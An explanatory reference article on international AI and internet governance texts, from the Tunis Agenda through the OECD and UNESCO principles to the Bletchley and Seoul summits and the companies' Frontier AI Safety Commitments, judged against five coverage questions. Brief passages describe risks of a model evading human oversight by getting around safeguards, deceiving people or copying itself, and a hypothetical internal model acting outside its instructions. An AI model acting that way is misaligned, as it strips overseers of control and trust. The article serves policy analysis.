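# Multilateral Digital Governance Instruments and Whether They Cover Advanced AI

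## What the instruments are and how to judge whether they cover advanced AI

Multilateral digital governance instruments are treaties, resolutions, compacts, declarations and sets of principles on digital technology that several governments have agreed to. The modern series starts with the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit that met in 2003 and 2005. It continues through the Global Digital Compact of 2024, the UN's text on digital cooperation, to the scientific panel and yearly dialogue on AI that the UN has set up since. Governments wrote the earliest of these texts long before advanced AI existed. Advanced AI, which many writers call frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those a developer uses internally before release. Whether an instrument covers such systems and their developers depends partly on its legal force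 and partly on what actions it calls for and from whom.

### Kinds of instrument and their legal force

A treaty creates legal duties between states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines one as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* adds that the parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties, a test that settles most doubtful cases. Once a treaty is in force, Articles 26 and 27 of the convention require its parties to perform it in good faith and bar them from using their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (text from the online legal database Trans-Lex, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, 1969).

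Adopting a treaty fixes its wording but does not bind any state. Each state then decides separately whether to consent to it, usually by ratifying it or by acceding later. A treaty can therefore take years to enter into force. A UN conference adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. Treaties generally bind governments, not companies, so a treaty affects a firm that trains AI models only when a government that has joined it passes or applies domestic law.

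Resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, are weaker. The United Nations Charter's *Chapter IV* empowers the Assembly to "make recommendations", and the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for people who run student simulations of the organisation, concludes that Assembly resolutions do not bind member states. Budget decisions are an exception. Under the same chapter of the Charter, the Assembly approves the UN's budget and divides the expenses among members, who must pay them, and a state that falls two full years behind normally loses its vote. The chapter also lets the Assembly create subsidiary bodies. So a resolution cannot oblige a government to regulate an AI developer, but it can create a panel or a yearly meeting and fund it. This may help explain why the UN's work on AI has produced new bodies more readily than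 new rules.

The treaty guide does not define "compact," and the word is little help in judging a text's legal force, which depends on how states adopted it. The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a General Assembly resolution, so it has only the force of a resolution.

Department of Justice Canada describes declarations as generally non-binding, with "political or moral force", and says states do not sign and ratify them. Governments often choose the word to signal that a text is non-binding. But the United Nations treaty guide lists exceptions. The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, and provisions of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have later become binding as customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states. The declarations of the 2023 and 2024 AI safety summits are non-binding.

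The last type of instrument is a voluntary promise by companies. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes a pledge that a group of Korean and global technology companies adopted at the 2024 Seoul summit, where leaders and ministers also issued two declarations. The companies made commitments only in the pledge, which governments did not join. A company does not violate international law by dropping such a promise.

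All of these instruments except the treaty are soft law, meaning agreed commitments that are not legally binding. Soft law can still lead to stronger norms, as Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* using the example of human rights, where states deliberately began with commitments that had wide membership but required little. But those norms took much of the twentieth century to develop, which makes human rights an awkward precedent for a technology that changes every year.

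### Consensus and voting

The Assembly can adopt a resolution by vote or by consensus, and the resolution has the same legal force either way. In a vote, a simple majority of members present and voting is enough on most subjects. The Charter requires two thirds for a list of "important questions", including the budget and recommendations on peace and security. Consensus means that members adopt the text without a vote. Any delegation can prevent consensus by asking for a vote, but the text may still pass. According to the United Nations guide, members adopt roughly 80 per cent of resolutions by consensus.

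Consensus differs from unanimity because a government may let a text through while disliking several paragraphs of it, and explain its reservations in a statement. The guide argues that a non-binding recommendation is more likely to be carried out if every government has agreed to the wording. That is plausible, but the guide offers no evidence on whether governments carry out consensus resolutions more faithfully. Seeking consensus can also weaken the text, since any delegation that can threaten a vote has some influence over the wording, and drafters usually keep its agreement by making the wording vaguer.

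Adoption without a vote can also hide divisions between states. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, one promoted by the United States and the other by China. Natorski found that the initial sponsors of the American text were mostly developed countries and those of the Chinese text developing ones. Two separate groups of supporting states followed, one of around 70 countries led by the United States and Morocco and one of around 80 led by China and Zambia.

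### Taking part and deciding

In the standard academic definition, which Natorski takes from the political scientist John Ruggie, "multilateral" means that three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles of conduct. "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, civil society, academics and technical experts are involved alongside governments. The term applies whether these groups have only a speaking slot or a share in the decision.

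In the AI processes that Natorski followed up to mid-2025, participants from outside government mostly just had a chance to speak. He found that governments controlled who set the agenda, who negotiated the final commitment and who had to carry it out. For example, more than 2,000 delegates took part in events at the 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, with industry, universities and civil society well represented, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint commitment before they arrived. When the UN drafted the Global Digital Compact, it similarly kept consultations with stakeholders separate from the negotiations between states.

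Natorski worked from public documents, his own attendance at meetings and a few anonymous interviews. These sources are good evidence of formal authority but poor evidence of informal influence. He acknowledges this limit, noting that companies and experts may shape what governments want before negotiations begin.

Chesterman instead emphasizes that while governments may decide the texts, private firms decide what they build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when they release it. A negotiation can exclude companies from drafting and still leave them with most of the important decisions.

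### What is distinctive about advanced AI

Few organisations build these systems, which matters a good deal for international rules. Chesterman writes that a small number of firms in a small number of countries control computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment. His article, a review essay on a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, relies on other people's research on the market and does not measure concentration itself.

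Concentration makes the task easier in one respect, because a rule would have to reach only a handful of developers, and the states that host them or supply their chips have power over them. American export controls on advanced semiconductors already limit who can obtain the computing power to train such systems. The drawback is that an instrument joined by nearly every government would still fail to achieve its purpose if one or two host governments stayed out. An election can also end such controls. In January 2025 the United States adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced models, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

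Most governments have had little part in international AI governance. A UN advisory body, for which Chesterman was principal researcher, reported in 2024 that only seven states belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred belonged to none.

Product safety rules can also apply too late for advanced AI, because they commonly take effect when a product reaches the market. A developer trains and tests a system, and may use it internally, before any customer sees it. In that time, thieves could copy the weights, or a system with access to computer networks could do damage during a test. By mid-2026, worries about cybersecurity had led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, though Chesterman notes that the arrangement was voluntary and its benchmarking process was classified.

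AI systems change faster than governments can draft rules for them. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers hurried to write generative AI into the bill, and the Act passed in 2024. Negotiators at the UN have many more parties to satisfy. Chesterman recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980: rules are easy to impose early on, when the risks are unclear, but harder to impose once the risks are clear. Drafters therefore have to choose how specific to be. A duty tied to a particular size or type of model may be out of date before the text is final, while a general principle will last much longer, largely because it requires little.

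### The five coverage questions

These texts differ so much in form that they are hard to compare without a fixed set of questions. The five questions below were devised for this reference, and no UN body or treaty uses them as a test.

1. **Scope.** Does the text apply to the most capable systems, including before release?
2. **Risks named.** Does it name severe risks such as loss of human control, large-scale cyberattack and biological misuse?
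3. **Who is obliged.** Does it address those who build the systems?
4. **What they must do.** Does it require a specific act, with a threshold or a date?
5. **Who checks.** Does anyone verify compliance, and does a breach have consequences?

Some answers will be partial. A text on "AI" in general nominally includes advanced AI, but if its provisions concern only the use of AI, they don't cover the months before release. Some of the UN's digital and AI texts also apply only to the "non-military domain". Natorski notes that the Netherlands and South Korea launched the General Assembly's separate resolution on military AI. A phrase such as "safe and trustworthy" does not count as covering risks, because it does not specify the danger.

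An instrument can oblige developers directly or oblige the state that has jurisdiction over them. Appealing to developers is much weaker. Chesterman points to this contrast in the Global Digital Compact, where states committed themselves to act but only "call[ed] on" technology companies. A promise to strengthen cooperation fails the test for a required act because nobody could ever show that a government had broken it.

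Legal force is a separate matter, because a voluntary code could do well on the first four questions and a binding treaty could do badly on all five.

### A worked example: notifying nuclear accidents

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is an example of a "yes". States adopted it at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna on 26 September 1986, exactly five months after the Chernobyl reactor accident. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect and was in force by 27 October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. The United States, Russia, China, France and India have joined. The full text is six pages long in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

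Article 1 defines its scope precisely, with a list of facilities and activities that begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and goes on to fuel plants, waste sites, transport, radioisotopes and power sources in space. The duty to notify arises when radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape, so a government cannot wait for the damage. The duty does not cover nuclear weapons, which are not on the list, or accidents that contaminate only the country where they happen. Governments "may notify" others of accidents outside Article 1 but are not required to.

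The risk could hardly be plainer: a release across a border that could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The Convention covers private companies indirectly, through their governments. Governments must report accidents, including those at facilities of "persons or legal entities" under their jurisdiction or control. A private company that runs a reactor has no duties under the Convention itself, but since its government must report the company's accidents, the government has good reason to make sure the company tells it about them. The same arrangement would work for AI developers.

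The text is also specific about what the state must do. It must notify the IAEA and the countries that the accident may physically affect "forthwith", giving the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly supply whatever information it has under eight headings, from the assumed cause to weather conditions and the predicted behaviour of the release. Every party must also keep a contact point available around the clock. But the text sets no limit in hours for "forthwith" and no radiation level for "radiological safety significance", so the state where the accident happened makes the first judgement on both.

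The Convention is weak on verification. The IAEA passes on what governments report, but no article gives it a right to inspect or sets a penalty for failing to report. If two parties disagree about the Convention and cannot settle the matter within a year, either may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out. States still opt out. Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, records that Uzbekistan did so when it joined in 2025.

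For example, in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up small amounts of ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. According to *Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), simulations from several countries placed the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals. A Russian institute convened an international commission, which met twice in early 2018 and reached no joint conclusion. ENSREG asked the Russian regulator about taking measurements on site and did not receive a positive answer. The IAEA, in a report quoted by the radiation-monitoring group Safecast, said it could not identify a location without "factual reporting" from the state of origin. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, measured stable isotopes caught in air filters and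 found them consistent with civilian nuclear activity, but by then the release had gone undeclared for more than two years.

None of this establishes a breach. The quantities that reached other countries were small, and the Convention requires notice only of releases that could be significant for safety there. Whether this release qualified depended on facts at the source, which no outsider had the right to inspect.

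## 2003 to 2021: internet summits and the first AI principles

The World Summit on the Information Society met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. It dealt mainly with how poorer countries would pay for digital networks and who should run the internet. AI was not on the agenda. But governments agreed terms there for sharing work with companies and civil society, and those terms came up again in 2021, when members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, negotiated the first worldwide text on the ethics of AI.

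### What Geneva and Tunis settled

In Geneva, governments agreed on principles and put off the question of institutions. They declared that the international management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with companies, civil society and international organisations fully involved. They then asked the UN Secretary-General to set up the Working Group on Internet Governance, whose *Background Report* lists its tasks as defining internet governance, identifying the policy issues, and developing a common understanding of who was responsible for what. The group included people from outside government and did not have to negotiate. An account published by Tudor Rose gives this as one reason it worked, since members could set out options instead of looking for a compromise.

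A subcommittee led by Pakistan's ambassador Masood Khan later met seven times between 13 and 15 November 2005 to negotiate the chapter on the internet, according to the World Summit on the Information Society's *Report of the resumed session of PrepCom-3*. The resulting *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), also issued by the summit, adopted the working group's definition. Under that definition, internet governance covers the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape the internet's evolution and use. Governments, the private sector and civil society develop and apply these "in their respective roles".

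Under the Agenda, authority over internet-related public policy is "the sovereign right of States". Companies have an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society does too, "especially at community level". Intergovernmental organisations help with coordination, and international organisations help develop technical standards.

Governments can read this list as confirming that states decide and everyone else contributes. Companies and campaign groups can point instead to the definition, which names them alongside governments, and to a line recommending a multi-stakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels". Both readings have remained in use. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (2013), wrote that the summit had recognised the multi-stakeholder model as the global model for internet governance. In the UNESCO talks of 2021, Iran asked for the record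 to show that it took its understanding of "multi-stakeholder" from the Tunis Agenda, presumably because the Agenda reserves policy authority to states.

The Tunis summit left open a dispute about equality between governments. In 2005 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) managed the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr, under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department had to approve each change to the list, a power no other government had. In response, the Tunis Agenda calls for "enhanced cooperation", which would let governments carry out their public policy responsibilities "on an equal footing", but not in day-to-day technical matters.

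The Agenda does not specify what enhanced cooperation consists of. It calls for the Secretary-General to start a process by the end of March 2006 and for "relevant organizations" to start one as well. Governments that wanted a new intergovernmental body could read this as a mandate for one, while the United States and its allies could read it as advice to existing organisations to work more closely with governments. Two UN working groups later took up the question, the second finishing in 2018, but neither produced agreed recommendations.

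### A forum that discusses and a body that decides

The Internet Governance Forum was the main institution to come out of the summit. Under the Tunis Agenda, the Secretary-General convenes it and invites all stakeholders. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss policy questions in the same meetings, and the Forum publishes its proceedings. It may identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations", but it has "no oversight function" and no part in running the internet. It cannot replace any existing institution. Its process is non-binding, so a company that hears a complaint there has no duty to respond.

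These limits probably made the Forum possible, because governments on both sides of the dispute over enhanced cooperation could accept a body that made no decisions against them. The Forum first met in Athens in 2006. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states promised to build on its work.

ICANN, a non-profit company founded in California in 1998, is also multi-stakeholder, but it makes decisions, which take effect through a chain of contracts. In 1999, for example, it adopted a policy on trademark disputes. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, need a contract with ICANN to sell names in domains such as .com. That contract requires them to apply the policy, and they write it into their customers' terms. When a trademark owner complains about a name, an independent panel decides the case. If the owner wins, the registrar cancels or transfers the name unless the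 holder goes to court within ten business days. A registrar that refuses to comply can lose its accreditation, and with it the right to sell those names.

New policies for these domains start in working groups that anyone can join. A council of registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users votes on their proposals, and ICANN's board normally adopts what the council approves. Governments sit on an advisory committee. Under the bylaws in force since 2016, the board needs a 60 per cent vote to reject the committee's consensus advice, so governments have considerable influence but no veto.

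In March 2014 the US government announced it would give up its special role, provided no government-led or intergovernmental body took over. ICANN's participants spent two years designing a replacement, which gave its community the power to remove directors and reject budgets. The Commerce Department's contract expired on 1 October 2016, and stewardship passed to ICANN and its community. ICANN is still a Californian company under the jurisdiction of US courts, so governments that objected to American influence got only part of what they wanted.

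ICANN's decisions hold mainly because it controls a shared resource that everyone in the business needs. If a domain is missing from the root zone, almost no one can reach it, and a company that set up a rival root would have trouble persuading anyone to use it. Even competitors gain from following a single list, because they all want an address to lead to the same place wherever a user types it. ICANN's narrow remit also helps, since it does not rule on what websites publish, a subject on which governments would never agree. The US government also backed ICANN for its first 18 years.

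ICANN has less authority where its contracts are weaker. Managers of country domains such as .fr largely set their own rules, and under the Tunis Agenda governments should stay out of decisions about one another's domains. A company doesn't need an entry in a shared list to train an AI model, as a domain does to work, and this difference is relevant to the later dispute over whether internet governance is a suitable model for AI.

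### The OECD Principles and the G20

The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, produced the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to its background notes, the OECD's digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, academia and the technical community met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee, which represents governments, turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation and approved it in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

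Forty-two countries initially adopted the OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019): the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By July 2021 the total was 46 governments, including the United States but not China, according to *AI Watch* by the law firm White & Case.

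China was involved with the OECD principles only through the G20, the group of major economies. G20 ministers included AI principles taken from the OECD text in a statement on trade and the digital economy, and G20 leaders "welcomed" these G20 AI Principles at Osaka in June 2019. Welcoming principles is a weaker act than adhering to them, and the G20 has no permanent secretariat to follow up on them.

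The first half of the OECD text sets out five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and the rule of law; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Governments that adhere should promote these principles, and the OECD "calls on" AI actors, including developers, to follow them. The second half recommends that governments invest in research, support access to data and computing, adapt their regulation, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but adherents are expected to do their best to carry it out.

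The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it added "content" to the outputs listed in its definition of an AI system, to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. The EU's AI Act uses a nearly identical definition, so the soft-law wording is now in binding law. Under the May 2024 revision, which added more on safety, people should have mechanisms, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or "exhibit[s] undesired behaviour". AI actors should also address intentional and unintentional misuse, and work with their suppliers and users to manage risk.

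OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that the revised principles would help policymakers by "addressing general-purpose and generative AI", but neither term appears in the operative text. The principles cover such systems because their definition of AI is broad, and no provision sets a higher standard for highly capable models than for simple systems such as spam filters. The review behind the revision did consider advanced AI, charting adherents' views on the top risks of "advanced AI systems" (OECD, 2024).

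Follow-up consists of reporting. The digital policy committee must report on implementation within five years of the revision and at least every ten years after that. The OECD also runs a public database of national policies. By May 2023, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, governments had reported over 1,000 initiatives in more than 70 jurisdictions. Governments supply these entries themselves, and there are far more jurisdictions in the database than adherents to the principles, so the count measures activity on AI policy but is poor evidence of the principles' effect.

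The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists adherence as a condition for joining the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental programme that merged its work with the OECD's in 2024 and had 46 members by February 2026. The condition gives governments one practical reason to adhere, but it puts no pressure on developers.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO needed two years and a much larger negotiation. Its members asked for a text in November 2019, and UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) describes what followed. Twenty-four independent experts wrote a first version in spring 2020 and revised it after a public consultation that summer. Forty-eight member states then sent comments. Government-nominated experts from 102 states met online in April 2021 but got through only a small part of the draft, so the chair organised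 three weeks of informal talks. In those talks, delegates worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The rapporteur assured states that they "were always in control" of the talks, which fits the pattern Natorski found in later AI negotiations.

States traded legal force for stronger wording when they negotiated the amendments. Russia proposed adding that members would apply the text "on a voluntary basis", and the others agreed. Delegates then declined to substantially soften the language on the role of businesses, partly because the whole text was now expressly voluntary. Russia and Iran also wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation, but a large majority refused, arguing that a non-binding text already did not affect national law.

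Some disagreements appear in the record but not in the text. Singapore warned that a line on sharing code or datasets in cases of serious threats to human rights did not specify who would receive the code or data. The text rejects legal personality for AI systems, but Japan thought it unwise to close that debate.

By UNESCO's account, 193 member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation in November 2021. The United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers, was not a member at the time and attended the negotiations as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

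UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, contains four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, and is considerably more detailed than the OECD's. Under it, governments should introduce impact assessments that cover human rights, labour and the environment. Developers should broadly test any system identified as a potential risk to human rights before putting it on the market. No one should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and humans should normally make life-and-death decisions. States and international organisations should also develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". This provision is the closest to a technical safety rule, but it has no deadline and does not assign the work to a particular body.

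UNESCO follows up mainly through readiness assessments, which help governments see how prepared they are to apply the Recommendation. It launched the method in Prague in December 2022. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains that staff turned the Recommendation's broad headings, such as law, education and infrastructure, into indicators. UNESCO and the country carry out the assessment together, producing a baseline and a draft action plan for the country. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes UNESCO as saying it has worked with nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America.

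In India, for example, UNESCO carried out the assessment with the government's IndiaAI Mission and a law firm, consulted more than 600 people and organisations, and examined governance, workforce skills and infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). UNESCO and India's technology ministry launched the report together. Such an assessment may well help a ministry that is writing its first AI policy, but it assesses a country, with that government's participation and at its request, and does not test any company's model. During the negotiations, Russia objected even to this, arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's business, although members had already agreed to limit the help to "interested" states.

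### How these texts answer the coverage questions

| | Tunis Agenda (2005) | OECD Principles (2019, revised 2024) | UNESCO Recommendation (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | No mention of AI | All AI systems, from design and testing to retirement | All AI systems, from research to termination |
| **Risks named** | None specific to AI | Misuse and "undesired behaviour", but no severe risk by name | Malicious and dual use, but no severe risk by name |
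| **Who is obliged** | States and internet bodies, politically | Adhering governments; a call on developers | Member states, voluntarily; guidance for developers |
| **What they must do** | Hold a forum; start "enhanced cooperation" | General duties of care, without threshold or date | Impact assessments and testing, without threshold or date |
| **Who checks** | Periodic UN reviews | OECD reports on governments' policies | Governments themselves, with UNESCO's help |

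The G20 principles get roughly the same answers as the OECD text of 2019, without the reporting and without the safety wording of 2024.

Both AI texts have a broad scope. They apply even before a product reaches the market, and their definitions are loose enough to include systems that did not exist when governments wrote them. UNESCO's negotiators deliberately declined to fix a single definition of AI, and they cut long lists from the draft partly because lists go out of date.

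Suppose a company in a country that has accepted both texts trains a powerful model and uses it only internally, and the model begins to act outside its instructions. Under the OECD principles, the company should be able to override the model or shut it down. UNESCO's call for testing before market release would not clearly apply, because the model is not on the market, but its more general request to monitor every stage of a system's life would apply. Neither text requires the company to tell its government what happened, or the government to tell anyone else. If the company did nothing, it would break no rule in either text, and neither the OECD nor UNESCO would have a procedure for finding out.

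## 2023 and 2024: the AI safety summits and the G7 process

Governments agreed on the first international texts written for advanced AI in late 2023. The G7 issued a code of conduct for developers on 30 October, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England on 1 November. A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced statements by leaders and ministers, and promises by companies. These texts are more specific about severe risks than the OECD and UNESCO texts, but far fewer governments took part.

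### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government under Rishi Sunak convened the first AI Safety Summit and invited a limited group of governments, the leading AI companies, and some academics and civil society organisations. Its invitation to China was contentious in Britain, and the former prime minister Liz Truss publicly asked Sunak to withdraw it. China attended and joined the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which also lists the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

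The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as some narrow systems that could cause harm. It sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, so what counts as frontier AI changes as the technology advances, and the declaration gives no way to decide whether a borderline model qualifies.

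The Bletchley Declaration warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through unintended problems of control, where a system does not follow human intent. Its signatories are especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Governments made modest promises in response. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They said developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. They looked forward to meeting again in 2024, the only date in the declaration.

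On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China had agreed to a general warning about frontier AI, but it was not on this list and took no part in the statement on how governments and developers would work together on testing.

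### The Seoul texts

The same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it, along with an annex on safety science and a longer statement that ministers agreed the next day. The leaders' declaration treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and adds little on specific dangers.

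The ministers' statement is more detailed and has wider backing, from 27 countries and the EU. Mexico and New Zealand were new, but Brazil, China and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley text, did not join this one. One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed the separate company promises.

Ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers did not include cyberattack, which the Bletchley text had named, among these severe risks.

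Ministers also limited their recognised role in setting up frameworks to "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which leaves out a model that a company uses only internally. In a separate line, they recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations without this limit, but that line doesn't require any government to order a test.

The most concrete plan concerned risk thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without further safeguards. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Ministers agreed to weaker wording, which set out a plan to work with companies and researchers "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris. That summit, held in February 2025, did not produce shared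 thresholds.

### The safety institutes and the scientific report

The summits' more lasting results were a report and a set of public bodies. After Bletchley, the UK government told Parliament about a "State of the Science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the launch of the first AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test models and research their safety. Other governments set up similar institutes. In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, the eleven parties stated a "shared ambition" for an international network and listed possible tasks for it, such as exchanging evaluations, monitoring incidents and sharing information about models.

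The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In an early joint exercise, institutes tested one of Meta's openly available Llama models and compared their methods. Small differences in how a tester prompts a model or scores its answers can change the result, so governments need this kind of work before they can rely on one another's findings. But the network has no power to demand access to a model, so its members depend on domestic law or the developer's consent.

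The network also depends on its members' politics. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Later that year the network dropped "safety" from its name.

Bengio's group published an interim report in time for the Seoul summit, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists contributors from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, and its secretariat is at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The report assesses evidence on what advanced systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree on policy can support it more easily. It also creates no duties, and governments don't have to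 explain why they ignore a finding. The UN AI Panel later took on a similar task under a UN mandate.

### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 began its work on AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. This work led to the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, a voluntary code with eleven actions. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks before and after deployment, secure their model weights, report on capabilities and limitations, and share information about incidents. They should also develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content.

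The G7 code of conduct lists specific risks that developers should pay attention to: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It sets no threshold at which any of these risks becomes unacceptable, and none of its actions requires a developer to stop.

At first nobody tracked whether developers applied the G7 code of conduct. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders said they would keep supporting efforts to put the code into operation, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for that purpose. Participating organisations fill in a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its first analysis, in September 2025, drew on answers from 20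 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology companies.

Published answers make it easier to compare companies, and a false answer could embarrass the company that gave it. But the OECD does not audit the reports, and a developer can decline to take part without consequence. Political support also seems to have weakened. The framework was updated in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders issued that June do not mention the Hiroshima Process.

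### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, clause by clause

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to stop if a model was too dangerous, which governments had not promised to do. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 companies, based in the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI governance documents, has the full text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's own policy for testing its models and deciding what to do about the results.

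Clause I requires companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It therefore covers models that customers have not yet used, although each company can decide how much testing during training is appropriate.

Under clause II, companies set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They should explain how they chose these thresholds, give examples, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". According to a note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Because each company sets its own thresholds, two developers could judge the same model differently and both comply.

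Clause III covers mitigations, the measures that keep risks below the thresholds. These include changes to how a model behaves and strong security for unreleased weights.

Under Clause IV, a framework must set out the process a company will follow if a model reaches a threshold, and that process must let the company continue "only if" it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. Companies also commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold. No other text from either summit or the G7 contains a promise this strong.

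The remaining clauses cover how companies manage this work and report on it. Companies must keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks (clause V) and assign people and resources to the work (clause VI). Clause VII has them report publicly on implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Clause VIII asks them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking, so a company with no outside checks can comply by saying so.

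An opening passage also lets companies' approaches under all eight clauses "evolve", provided the companies publish their reasons. Some flexibility was sensible while the science was unsettled, but the passage doesn't distinguish between improving a method and abandoning a promise.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, covers the 16 original signatories and four that joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the 20 had published a framework. Six had not: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI). IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that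 runs on devices.

It is harder to tell whether the frameworks contain what the text calls for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks but does not grade them. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. By this count, only six of the 20 signatories had published conditions for halting both, as they promised in clause IV: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

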